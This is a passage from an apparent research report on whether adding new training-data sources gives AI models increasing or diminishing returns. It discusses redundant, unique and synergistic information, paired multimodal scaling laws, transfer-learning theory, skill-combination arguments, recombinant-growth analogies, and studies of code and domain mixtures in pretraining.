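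This pattern can break in two ways. First, an all-or-nothing measure can make sources look like complements, worth more together than separately. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that this can happen with the value of evidence for making a decision, even when the pieces of evidence are very simple, because it may take several of them to change the decision. Second, two facts can together answer a question that neither answers alone, which a count of facts doesn't capture.

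### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Information theory can measure this overlap. An input here is something a person or model consults to answer a question, such as a test result or a photograph, and is not the same as a data source. The information an input provides about an answer is the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty, usually counted in bits. An input that narrows eight equally likely answers to four provides 1 bit.

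Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, use a method called partial information decomposition to split the information that two inputs provide about an answer into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Redundant information is available from either input, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together.

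Suppose, adapting one of their examples, that a patient has one of three equally likely diseases, A, B or C. One test is positive only for B and the other only for C. Together they always identify the disease, which removes all 1.585 bits (log₂ 3) of uncertainty. Each test alone removes 0.918 bits.

| Part | Bits |
|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.585 |
| Unique to the test for B | 0.333 |
| Unique to the test for C | 0.333 |
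| Synergistic | 0.333 |
| Total | 1.585 |

Williams and Beer calculate the redundant part by taking each possible answer, working out how much information each input provides about it, and keeping the smaller amount. They then average these amounts over the answers. Here the less helpful test always rules out one of the three diseases, which provides log₂ 3 − log₂ 2, or 0.585 bits. The synergistic part arises because only two negative results together establish that the patient has disease A.

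The two tests provide 1.585 bits together, less than the 1.837-bit sum of their separate contributions. Their interaction is therefore −0.25, which makes them substitutes by the definition used earlier in the report. The interaction is the synergy (the 0.333 bits that come only from combining the tests) minus the redundancy (the 0.585 bits they share), so a negative value shows only that the redundancy is larger.

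Similarly, a developer who measures a model trained on code, another trained on mathematics and a third trained on both has three numbers, but needs four to separate the overlap, the two unique parts and the bonus from combination. In the "substitutes" row of the first table in this report, the interaction of −3 could come from 3 points of overlap and no bonus, or from 8 points of overlap and a bonus of 5. The net figure is enough to forecast the next gain, but predicting whether gains will start to rise requires both parts, because the overlap and the bonus may change at different rates as the collection grows.

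Synergy can also account for all of the information. If two people each toss a coin, seeing one coin tells you nothing about whether the two match, but seeing both does. In a less contrived example from *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), the answer is the sum of two unrelated quantities and random noise. Each quantity alone provides about 0.20 nats of information about the answer, and the two together provide 0.55, about 35% more than the total of the separate amounts.

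*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that diminishing returns are guaranteed if the inputs are independent of each other once the answer is fixed. Two witnesses who saw the same car and make unrelated mistakes about its colour meet this condition, so the second witness adds less than they would alone. The coins don't meet it, because if we know that they match, seeing one tells us the other. By analogy, sources that offer separate evidence for the same conclusions should mostly be substitutes, and synergy should come from sources that hold different parts of one problem.

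The theory gets much harder with more than two inputs. Three inputs already produce 18 parts, partly because information can be available from either one input or the other two combined. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no decomposition can always meet a set of reasonable-looking requirements. One requirement is that no part should be negative, but in the paper's three-input example, one part comes out at −1 bit or lower. The compounding hypothesis is about long sequences of sources, for which researchers have no agreed measure.

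### A task that needs two inputs at once

Williams and Beer's parts describe the information available when a question comes up, but not what kind of data a model needs to learn to use each part. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, tested this with models that take two kinds of input, such as an image and a sound recording. Some training examples were paired, with both inputs and the correct answer, and others were unpaired, with one input and the answer. Ma and Narayanan held the number of images and the number of recordings fixed, and varied how many came in pairs.

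In their main task, the image shows four handwritten digits, the recording contains four spoken digits, and the answer is a four-digit number.

- The first digit of the answer is the first digit in the image.
- The second is the second digit in the recording.
- The third is the third digit in both, which always agree.
- The fourth is the sum of the image's fourth digit and the recording's, modulo 10 (only the last digit of the sum counts).

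If the image shows 7358 and the recording is of 2956, the answer is 7954, with a last digit of 4 because 8 + 6 = 14. The first two digits of the answer use unique information, the third uses redundant information, and the fourth uses synergistic information. Knowing only that the image ends in 8 leaves all ten possibilities for the answer's last digit equally likely.

The other two tasks use existing datasets. VQA-v2 contains questions about photographs, and a model can answer many of them correctly from the question alone. In NLVR2, the model has to decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs, and the designers built the dataset so that neither the sentence nor the photographs alone would be enough. Ma and Narayanan estimated how much of each kind of information the tasks contain.

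| Task | Redundant | Unique to images | Unique to sound or text | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.76 nats | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| VQA-v2 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 1.61 | 0.14 |
| NLVR2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

Loss fell on all three tasks as the share of paired examples rose. Extra unpaired examples reduced the redundant and unique parts of the loss but never the synergistic part. Adding another 24,000 unpaired images or recordings to a small training set for the digit task cut the average loss from 1.26 to 1.10 nats, with no improvement on the fourth digit. In a set four times as large, the same proportional increase made almost no difference. On NLVR2, unpaired examples didn't help.

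Unpaired examples became more useful when a model had more paired ones. On VQA-v2, adding 124,000 unpaired questions cut the loss by 0.92 nats when the model had 128 pairs and by 1.20 nats when it had about 4,000. The two kinds of data are therefore complements, since the same unpaired questions reduced the loss by about 30% more when the model had more pairs.

The digit task suggests why. Every test question in these experiments came with both inputs, so a model trained on few pairs had little practice at ignoring the irrelevant one. When the researchers removed the irrelevant input at test time, extra pairs no longer helped with the first two digits of the answer and slightly hurt the third. The pairs seem to have taught the models to use their existing skills when both inputs were present, without improving the skills themselves.

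### A threshold before the gain

Unlike the loss on the other digits, the loss on the fourth digit stayed at the level of random guessing as the number of pairs grew, and then began to fall. Ma and Narayanan describe the threshold with a rule that the model needs to see at least about 2,900 different pairs, and about 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. With 10 passes through the data, the second condition requires 4,000 different pairs. With 20 passes it requires only 2,000, so the minimum of 2,900 applies.

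The 2,900 figure is a fitted minimum. In other runs of the same task, the threshold ranged from 12,000 to 32,000 pairs, depending on the network's design and how heavily the loss weighted the fourth digit. On NLVR2 the threshold varied at random. Half of the runs would be expected to get past guessing with about 2,550 pairs, and some runs never did.

They model the gate with a synergistic loss proportional to 1/(1 + (n/n*)^γ), where n is the number of pairs, n* is the number that halves the loss, and γ sets how sharply the loss falls. The table uses 2,900 for n* and 2 for γ, a value chosen for illustration.

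| Pairs | Synergistic loss removed | Gain from the latest 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 11 points |
| 2,000 | 32% | 21 |
| 3,000 | 52% | 20 |
| 4,000 | 66% | 14 |
| 5,000 | 75% | 9 |
| 6,000 | 81% | 6 |

The second thousand pairs are worth nearly twice as much as the first, and after that returns diminish. Ma and Narayanan show the same pattern for the two inputs. Before the gate opens, more images make recordings more valuable and vice versa, provided that some of the additions are pairs. Afterwards, the two become substitutes. This synergy would give a burst of increasing returns for each new combination, but returns would compound only if the later bursts were larger.

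The order of training also mattered. When all the pairs came first, the model learned the fourth digit, then lost it through interference while training on unpaired examples. Putting the pairs last reduced the synergistic loss by only 0.15 nats, compared with 0.60 when paired and unpaired examples were mixed.

### A scaling law with a term for synergy

Ma and Narayanan built these results into a scaling law that gives each kind of information its own term:

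L = E + redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

E is the loss that remains for a model of fixed size, however much data it gets. The redundant term shrinks with the combined number of images and recordings, and each unique term shrinks with the number of its own input. The synergistic term shrinks only with the number of pairs. The researchers also adapted six published laws to include pairing, and proved that all but one can only treat the two inputs as substitutes or as independent. The Chinchilla law has the same limitation.

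To test the laws, they fitted each one to runs in which fewer than half of the examples were paired, then used it to predict the loss when all were. The new law's average error was 3.2%, against 10.4% for the best published law. That comparison somewhat overstates the new law's advantage. The researchers tried sixteen versions, with errors from 3.2% to 11.1%, and the best one has 12 adjustable constants, while its closest competitor has 8. When they instead used small datasets to predict the results of larger ones, the errors were 4.5% and 5.1%. The synergy term seems to matter mainly for predicting the effect of changing the share of paired examples.

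Pairs also tend to cost more than separate examples. If a pair cost two or three times as much, the best purchase under the new law would be a mixture of both for the digit task and VQA-v2, and only pairs for NLVR2.

### Sources side by side

A model trained on a million images of digits and a million recordings of digits does no better than chance on the fourth digit of the answer if none of the images and recordings are paired, even though the data contain all the information required for that digit. The extra gain from combining sources depends on examples that join them, and adding a new source doesn't automatically provide those examples. To get this gain from code and mathematics, a developer may also need a third body of text in which people use one to do the other.

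The evidence for this comes from small classification tasks, with only labeled training examples and networks of between about 480,000 and 210 million parameters. Ma and Narayanan didn't study pretraining, in which a model predicts parts of its own input. In pretraining, the pairing of different kinds of data can itself be the training signal, as it may be when developers train one model on text, images and sound. For VQA-v2 and NLVR2, Ma and Narayanan started from networks already trained on images together with text, so those models weren't learning to connect the two from scratch.

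The digit task is also an extreme case, because its designers chose an operation that makes each input useless alone. On VQA-v2, the dataset closest to ordinary questions, synergy made up only about 6% of the information. Unlike images and recordings, code and mathematics share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary, and a single web page can contain both. Ordinary web text may therefore already contain examples that combine sources, or a language model may be able to connect facts from separate documents.

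## Why might each new source be worth more than the last?

Ma and Narayanan's experiments produced only one burst of increasing returns, but theorists have offered several reasons why later sources might keep bringing larger gains. Sources may share structure that a model has to learn only once. Skills learned from different sources may also combine, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of sources.

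### Structure that many tasks share

A program can learn to recognise handwritten letters by treating each letter as a separate task, such as deciding whether an image shows an A. All of these tasks get easier if the program first straightens tilted images. If it learns to do this from the first few letters, it doesn't have to learn it again for the rest.

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, calculated how much data this can save. His model is a neural network in two parts. The first part turns each input into k features, such as the slant of a stroke, and has W adjustable weights that every task shares. The second part has about k weights for each task. If the network learns n tasks together to a fixed accuracy, then, leaving out constants, it needs at most about

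examples per task = k + W/n

Suppose that W is 100,000 and k is 1,000.

| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,010 | 10,100,000 |

Learning ten tasks takes only 9% more data than learning one, because each task after the first adds 1,000 examples to the total, about a hundredth of what it would need alone. That number never falls below 1,000, because data from other tasks can't teach the part specific to each task. The number of tasks learned stays at zero until the model has about 100,000 examples, then rises by one for every additional 1,000, so returns jump suddenly and are constant after that.

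How much data a model saves by learning tasks together depends on how much the tasks share. If they share nothing, the tenth task needs as much data as the first. If they share everything, the data needed per task keeps falling as 1/n, where n is the number of tasks. Baxter also proved a lower bound of the same form for a version of the problem with yes-or-no features, so the minimum data per task doesn't seem to result from a loose proof.

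Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, asked what happens when the new task arrives later. A model trains on t earlier tasks with n examples each, keeps the features it has learned, and then gets m examples of a new task. In simplified form, the limit on its error on the new task is

(1/ν) × √((H + tF)/(nt)) + √(F/m)

H measures the complexity of the shared part, F the complexity of each task's own part, and ν how varied the earlier tasks were. The first term is the error from learning the shared part imperfectly, and the second is the error from learning the new task's own part. A model that ignored the earlier tasks would have a limit of about √((H + F)/m).

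If H is 10,000, F is 100, ν is 1 and every task has 10,000 examples, the limit is 1.00 for a model that learns the new task alone. It falls to 0.43 after 10 earlier tasks, 0.24 after 100 and 0.20 after 1,000, and it never gets below 0.20 however many tasks come first. (The formula omits constants, so only the comparison between these numbers means anything.)

The variety of the earlier tasks matters a lot. If none of them used some feature, a model can't have learned it from their data, so that data won't help with a new task that depends on the feature. If ν were 0.1 instead of 1, the limit after 100 earlier tasks would be 1.51, which is worse than learning the new task alone. A developer who wants the next source to be easy to learn from should therefore prefer earlier sources that require different abilities.

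It is less clear whether more data on the old tasks would help too. Tripuraneni and colleagues cite an earlier result in which the shared error shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, so extra examples of the old tasks don't help with a new one. In their own result every example helps, but this assumes that all tasks have the same kind of input and that the earlier ones are varied enough.

Both theories also assume that the tasks are related. Baxter's guarantee holds only on average, across new tasks from the same "environment" as the old ones. If the learned features allow an average error of 2%, up to a tenth of new tasks could still have errors of 20% or more. The guarantee does not cover sources outside the environment, which might include protein sequences for a model trained on legal documents.

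In practice, models may learn the shared part from fewer tasks than the theory suggests. Baxter's proof calls for about as many tasks as the features have weights. But in an experiment he reports, features with several hundred thousand weights, learned from 400 Japanese characters, were good enough to classify about 2,600 others.

If a model learns the shared part of its tasks quickly, the next task needs little data sooner, but the savings in data also stop growing sooner. A model that has read most of the web has probably learned much of what different kinds of text have in common. Its next skill may therefore need little data, which experiments on trained models can test, but no less than the skill before it. For returns to keep rising this way, the separate part of each task would also have to keep shrinking. This might happen if the model learned from a new source that something seemingly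 specific to one task was common to many.

### Combining skills

A model might also get more out of what it has learned by combining skills. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue that as a model scales up, it gets better at combinations of skills almost as fast as it gets better at single skills, even if it has never seen most of the combinations.

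They assume the following about text and about models:

- Understanding language takes a large set of skills, and each short text calls on k of them, picked at random. To work out who "they" are in a sentence about councillors who refused demonstrators a permit because they feared violence, a reader needs grammar, a sense of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood a text, and the model's loss on these questions closely tracks its reducible loss on ordinary text.
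- Reducible loss falls with data and model size according to a scaling law.

They assume nothing about how the model learns or which texts it gets wrong. Because the skills are mixed at random, a small set of mistakes can't spoil many skills at once. The resulting guarantees have a form such as "for at least 80% of skills, the model makes mistakes on at most 16% of the texts that use them". The argument then extends to pairs of skills:

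1. Count a text as a mistake if the model's loss on its questions is at least one half. A model with average loss δ then makes mistakes on at most a fraction 2δ of texts.
2. Join the texts together at random in twos. A joined text contains a mistake if either half does, so at most 4δ of the joined texts contain one.
3. Scale the model up until its loss is δ/2. Now at most 2δ of the joined texts contain a mistake, the same limit as for single texts before.
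4. A joined text uses 2k random skills, which are the same thing as k random pairs of skills. The guarantee that used to hold for single skills therefore holds for pairs.

Arora and Goyal assume that a tenfold increase in scale halves the reducible loss, which roughly matches a data exponent of 0.28. In their example with 10,000 skills, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is already good at each skill individually. Each further tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills the model can combine.

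| Training tokens | Skills combined | Number of such combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 | 10⁴ |
| 100 billion | 2 | 10⁸ |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 trillion | 8 | 10³² |

The largest model's training data can't have included more than a tiny fraction of the 10³² combinations of eight skills, so most of the model's competence at them must come from generalisation.

Whether this counts as compounding depends on whether we measure the size of the skill combinations or their number. The size doubles with each tenfold increase in data, so it grows more slowly than the data, and returns per token diminish. The number grows very quickly, but most combinations of eight skills are probably useless. In this theory, pairs of skills also improve no faster than single skills, and they reach the same level only after ten times as much scaling.

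The proof has a weakness that matters for the compounding hypothesis. It forms combinations by joining unrelated texts, without adding a question that spans both. A model could pass by resolving a pronoun in a news story and then separately adding up a shopping list. It wouldn't have to use the result of one skill as the input to the other, which is what most people would mean by combining them.

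The assumption of random mixing is also doubtful. Few texts require both medieval law and organic chemistry, and Arora and Goyal acknowledge that the guarantee covers only texts like those in the training data. They extend the theory to collections of several kinds of text, such as news, mathematics and code, but the extended theory applies only within each kind and can't predict how fast loss falls in any of them. It therefore gives no reason to expect a model to combine a skill found only in code with one found only in chemistry. The link between the test questions and the loss is also an assumption. Arora and Goyal prove something like it only for an artificial question about which of two lists contains the next word.

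Their theory predicts that, at the same loss, texts that use more skills at once give stronger guarantees, so university textbooks should teach a model more than primary school readers. They knew of no study that had isolated this effect. If it is real, a modest amount of text in which people use code to do mathematics could be worth more than a much larger amount of code or mathematics alone.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) represents skills as points in a random network. A link joins two skills if the model can combine them directly, and the model can do a task if chains of links connect all the skills the task needs. Random networks of this kind have a well-known threshold at an average of one link per skill. Below it the network consists of small fragments, but above it a single large cluster forms and quickly grows to include most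 of the skills.

| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the cluster | Chance that five given skills are all in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.90 |

The second link per skill adds 0.32 to the chance of success, the third adds 0.41 and the fourth adds 0.17. A source that supplies new links can therefore be worth more than the one before it, until most skills belong to the cluster. Accuracy rises less abruptly on a task that mixes skills of different levels, because overall accuracy is an average of several such curves. The digit task follows the same pattern. Returns would keep rising only if new sources kept bringing in whole sets of unconnected skills.

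### Counting combinations

If every new source can combine with every old one, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of sources. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n sources, so 10 sources form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. The eleventh source adds 10 new pairs, and the twenty-first adds 20. If pairs have positive value on average, later sources add more value than earlier ones.

Economists have used the same arithmetic to explain economic growth. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a numerical version that starts with 100 ideas and supposes that 1% of pairs are useful. The 4,950 possible pairs yield about 49 new ideas, for a total of 149. Those 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield 61 more. The next four rounds yield about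 109, 288, 1,332 and 17,000. For several rounds the growth looks like an ordinary exponential trend, and then it becomes much faster.

Weitzman didn't expect an explosion to last. His main conclusion was that growth is limited by our capacity to turn a huge number of possible ideas into usable ones, much more than by the supply of possibilities. Training data probably has a similar bottleneck. In the digit task, a model learned to combine images and recordings only after it had seen thousands of them together. If each pair of sources needed its own set of combined examples, 10 sources would need 45 sets and 20 sources would need 190.

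A large number of combinations may also be worth surprisingly little. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) treats each combination as a random draw and asks how good the best one is. He shows that if very good draws are rare enough, the economy grows only at a steady exponential rate, even when the number of draws grows combinatorially.

Suppose the chance that a combination of sources is worth more than a given value halves with every extra point. Ten sources have roughly 1,000 possible combinations of any size, and the best is worth about 10 points. Twenty sources have roughly a million, and the best is worth about 20. Each new source doubles the number of combinations and adds about one point to the best, so returns are constant. If only pairs count, ten sources have 45 combinations, the best worth about 5.5 points, and twenty have 190, the best worth about 7.6, so returns diminish.

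This arithmetic applies when only the best combination matters, as when researchers look for one good drug. When many combinations are useful at once, their values add up, and the total depends on how quickly the average value falls.

That question came up in an old dispute about communications networks. Metcalfe's law holds that a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users, because each user can connect with all the others. Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006), in *Metcalfe's law is wrong*, proposed that value grows only as n log n. *Metcalfe's Law overestimates value* (2006) quotes them as saying that value grows with the square only if all connections are equally valuable.

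The logarithm comes from ranking each user's contacts by value. If your second most useful contact is worth half as much to you as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, then the total value of your contacts grows as the logarithm of the number of users, n, and the value of the whole network grows as n log n.

Returns still increase if value grows as n log n, because n log n grows faster than n, as Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) point out in an earlier version of the argument. People sometimes mistake the formula for a refutation of increasing returns. Using natural logarithms, the tenth user adds 3.3 units of value, the hundredth 5.6 and the thousandth 7.9, so each user adds more than the last, but by a shrinking margin. Under the square law, they would add 19, 199 and 1,999.

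Connections can also do harm. *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law*, by a referee of the 2006 article, argues that many networks eventually lose value as they grow, because spam and quarrels multiply. The equivalent for data is interference between sources. The introduction to Metcalfe's guest post replying to the article, *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking*, makes the sensible point that affinity between members matters as well as their number. Code is more closely related to mathematics than to recordings of birdsong, but a count of pairs gives both pairings the same weight.

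### A worked example

Suppose the first source adds 10 points on its own and each later source adds 20% less than the one before, after subtracting what the model already gets from other sources. Suppose also that every pair of sources adds 0.5 points. The eighth source then adds 2.1 points on its own and 3.5 through the seven new pairs it forms, for a total gain of 5.6.

The table compares this case with three others in which the pairs are worth less. In the "ranked partners" column, a new source's best partner adds 0.5 points, the second-best adds half as much, the third-best adds a third as much, and so on, as in the n log n argument. In the "five pairs at most" column, the developer can use only five new pairs per source, which is a simple version of Weitzman's bottleneck. In the last column, the value of new pairs also falls by 20% with each source.

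| Source | Every pair adds 0.5 | Ranked partners | Five pairs at most | Pair value falls 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 4th | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 8th | 5.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 9th | 5.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 12th | 6.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 20th | 9.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 30th | 14.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.04 |

When every pair adds 0.5 points, gains fall until the eighth source and then rise, and from the twenty-first source onwards each adds more than the first did. A forecaster who saw only the first eight would reasonably conclude that returns diminish. With ranked partners, gains fall to about 1.9 at the twenty-first source and then rise to only 2.6 at the hundredth, so returns technically compound in the end, but too slowly for anyone to notice. In the last two columns gains never rise.

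The first column is also sensitive to how much each pair adds. If each pair added 0.1 points instead of 0.5, the gain from each new source would keep falling until the fifteenth, which would add only 1.8 points. It is uncertain whether developers will ever have enough distinct kinds of data to get past that low point.

Any argument that counts pairs of sources has a problem, because the number of sources depends partly on how we label them. A developer with code and mathematics has one pair. If we relabel the same data as Python, C, algebra and geometry, there are six pairs, but the model is no better. The value of each pair must therefore shrink as we divide the sources more finely. A fixed 0.5 points per pair makes sense only if we first settle what counts as one source, and we should settle that by measuring how training mixtures behave.

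### When developers use the best data first

Developers tend to use the richest and cheapest data first, so gains could keep falling even if each source complemented all the others.

It often would. Take five sources worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 points alone, and let each pair add some fixed bonus.

| Bonus per pair | Gains, best source first | Gains, worst source first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
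| 1 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 |
| 2 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 |
| 3 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 |

With a bonus of 1, all the sources are complements, and the weakest one adds 6 points when it comes last, compared with 2 alone. Gains still fall at every step, because each source is 2 points weaker than the one before and gets only 1 more point of bonus. Adding the same sources in the opposite order makes gains rise, even with no bonus. Order doesn't change the total in any row, only how that total is divided among the sources.

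The objection is therefore right about forecasts, which depend on whether the bonus can outweigh the decline in quality. But falling gains over time don't show that sources are substitutes. Testing that requires measuring what the same source adds to a small collection and to a large one.

If no source makes another more valuable, as with simple coverage, gains can rise only when the developer uses the weaker sources first. So if developers always picked the source that added the most, a run of rising gains from equal amounts of data would be strong evidence of complementarity. The inference fails if the later source wasn't available earlier, if it was too expensive, or if the developer misjudged its value. All three seem common in AI. In 2015, developers couldn't have bought large collections of expert demonstrations at any sensible price, and probably wouldn't have known how to use them.

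### What compounding requires

Let vₙ be the nth source's own value after subtracting overlap, and bₙ the bonus from combining it with earlier sources, less any interference. On a fixed scale and for equal amounts of data, the next source adds more than this one if and only if

bₙ₊₁ − bₙ > vₙ − vₙ₊₁

For new sources to keep becoming more valuable, the bonus must grow by more than a source's own value falls, either at every step or on average over a long run of sources. Shared structure therefore can't produce lasting compounding by itself. It makes each new task much easier to learn, but there is a limit to how much it can help.

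Once own values are close to zero, they can't fall much further, so whether gains keep growing depends on the bonus. If the bonus comes from pairs, it equals the number of earlier sources, n − 1, times the average value of a new pair. For the bonus to keep growing, that average has to fall more slowly than 1/(n − 1). If it halves whenever the number of earlier sources doubles, the bonus stays flat. In the n log n pattern the average falls just slowly enough, which is why gains in that column of the worked example eventually rise, though slowly. A steady 20% fall per source is too fast. Combinations of three or more sources would make growth easier to sustain, because their number grows faster than the number of pairs, but a model would also need some way to learn to use them.

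Getting the full bonus also requires the capacity to exploit the new pairs. The nth source offers n − 1 of them, so this capacity has to grow with every source. It could take the form of training examples that join two kinds of data, room in the model, or researchers' time. Better models might supply some of it by doing part of the research themselves. If capacity is fixed, as in the "five pairs at most" column, the bonus stops growing after the sixth source, no matter how many combinations are still untried.

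## Do the sources in a training mixture strengthen one another?

A direct test of whether two sources strengthen each other compares four models: one trained on neither source, one on each source alone, and one on both. Few studies do this. More often, researchers fix the total amount of data, vary the mixture, and find that some mixture beats ordinary text alone, which is weaker evidence of mutual strengthening than it seems.

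Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 units of data. Text adds the square root of its amount to the model's score, and code adds half the square root of its amount. Training only on text gives a score of 10, training only on code gives 5, and the best mixture, with 20% code, gives 11.2. The two sources are independent, since neither changes what the other adds. The mixture scores higher because returns to each source diminish, so the first 20 units of code add 2.2 points while the last 20 units of text would add only 1.1.

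### Code and ordinary text

Much of the research concerns code. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on text and code did better on reasoning tests than a text-only model with 13 billion. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the smaller model had also trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens compared with 26.5 billion.

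Petty and colleagues controlled for this by training models of 374 million parameters on two series of mixtures. In one, code replaced up to 90% of the text while the total stayed at 132 billion tokens. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of text and added code until it made up half of the total. More code improved scores on arithmetic and on tasks with a formal output, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula. It could also lower scores on tests of grammar, word forms and factual knowledge. Across a large collection of varied tasks, code raised scores on the best quarter and made results more uneven.

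Training on code helps a model in some other subjects and interferes with others. But transfer alone doesn't make two sources complements, because code might add the same 5 points to a mathematics score however much mathematics the model had trained on.

The two sources in this experiment also overlapped, because code files contain comments in plain English. Petty and colleagues suspect that seeing code next to a description of what it does matters for the tasks that code helps with. That would fit Ma and Narayanan's finding that models learn to combine two kinds of input from examples that join them.

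Beyond a certain share of the training mixture, adding code does more harm than good. According to *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pools data on existing models, the best share of code for reasoning in ordinary language is 15% to 25%. The square-root example has its optimum in the same range even though its sources don't strengthen one another, so an optimum of this kind can't show whether the sources in a real mixture do.

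The benefit may be narrower after pretraining. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared three fine-tuned versions of each of 14 models, one trained on code, one on ordinary language, and one on an equal mixture. One of the two versions trained on some code did best on all the code-writing tasks, on 86% of the tasks in mathematics and code understanding, and on 64% of the ordinary-language tasks. The last figure is about what chance would produce, since one of those two would win about 67% of the time if all three versions were equally good.

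### Eight domains in 52 models

In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis look for both effects in models trained by others. They collected 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, sorted each model's training data into eight domains (books, code, encyclopedias, law, mathematics, question-and-answer sites, science and the web), and measured the models on 11 benchmarks. They call both effects "synergy", but this report keeps them separate. Their first-order terms measure transfer from a domain to a benchmark, and their second-order terms measure complementarity between two domains.

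The first-order terms change the data exponent of the scaling law. Each domain has a coefficient for each benchmark, weighted by the domain's share of the tokens. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the coefficient is +1.34 for mathematics, +0.47 for code, −0.45 for web text and −0.90 for books. Switching a tenth of the training tokens from web text to mathematics would therefore raise the HumanEval exponent by about 0.18.

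Hamidieh and colleagues also fitted the ordinary scaling law separately to groups of models trained on different versions of one text collection. The HumanEval exponent was 0.45 with the full mixture and 0.18 with the code removed. The table shows how many times the starting amount of data is needed to halve the data term once, twice and three times.

| Data term cut to | Full mixture (0.45) | Without code (0.18) |
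|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4.7 times | 47 times |
| 1/4 | 22 times | 2,200 times |
| 1/8 | 102 times | 104,000 times |

The better mixture needs far less data, but returns diminish in both columns, and slightly faster with the better mixture. After the data doubles, the next token reduces the data term 37% as much as before at an exponent of 0.45, compared with 44% as much at 0.18. The larger exponent means that each token reduced the data term more to begin with.

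These two exponents are rough. They come from a handful of models per mixture, none with more than a billion parameters. Bigger models also tended to have more training data, so the fit can't reliably separate the effects of size and data. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the best-fitting data exponent could vary tenfold with almost no change in the quality of the fit, though the domain coefficients were much more stable. Removing code unsurprisingly hurts performance on a coding test, but that is little evidence of whether code makes other sources more valuable.

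### The evidence for pairs

The formula's second-order terms estimate how pairs of domains interact. When a model has trained on two complementary domains, these terms add effective data, in an amount that depends on the logarithm of the number of tokens in the scarcer domain. The largest pair coefficients are +2.55 for code with science, +2.40 for code with mathematics, and +2.39 for question-and-answer sites with web text. The clearest negative pair is mathematics with books.

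Because the bonus grows logarithmically, it works like a larger data exponent, and returns to more of the same mixture still diminish. The formula also multiplies each pair coefficient by the sum of the two domains' own coefficients on the benchmark. A positive pair coefficient therefore adds effective data on benchmarks where the two domains' net effect is positive and subtracts it where their net effect is negative.

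To see how much the new terms matter, Hamidieh and colleagues fitted the formulas to four-fifths of the models at a time and predicted the rest. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 when predictions are perfect. The ordinary scaling law, which doesn't account for domains, scored 0.41 on HumanEval, and adding the first-order terms raised this to 0.92. The median across benchmarks was 0.906.

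Adding the pairs raised the median only to 0.912. It slightly lowered the mean, from 0.906 to 0.903, and the worst result on any benchmark, from 0.874 to 0.866. An older formula with no explicit pair terms, adapted to include model size and total data, reached a median of 0.910, though its worst benchmark result was much lower. A model's training data clearly matters for prediction, but the evidence that particular pairs matter is weak.

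Before fitting, the researchers replaced each score with the model's rank among the 52 and mapped the ranks onto a bell curve so that they could compare very different benchmarks. This is another reason for caution, because such a rescaling can create or remove an interaction, as squaring the scores did in the first table of this report.

However, the synergy in the positive pairs doesn't seem to come from similar subject matter. The researchers scored how similar the typical content of paired domains was, with 1 meaning identical. Code with science and code with mathematics both scored 0.31, while web text with books scored 0.50 and showed no synergy.

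Of the seven pairs in that comparison, two showed strong synergy, one showed weak synergy and four showed none. If that is typical, a new domain would have strong synergy with one or two others and little or none with the rest. This looks more like the "ranked partners" column in the previous section, where gains flattened out, than the column where every pair added the same amount. But the sample is small and unrepresentative, covering only seven of 28 possible pairs.

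### Training on the predicted mixtures

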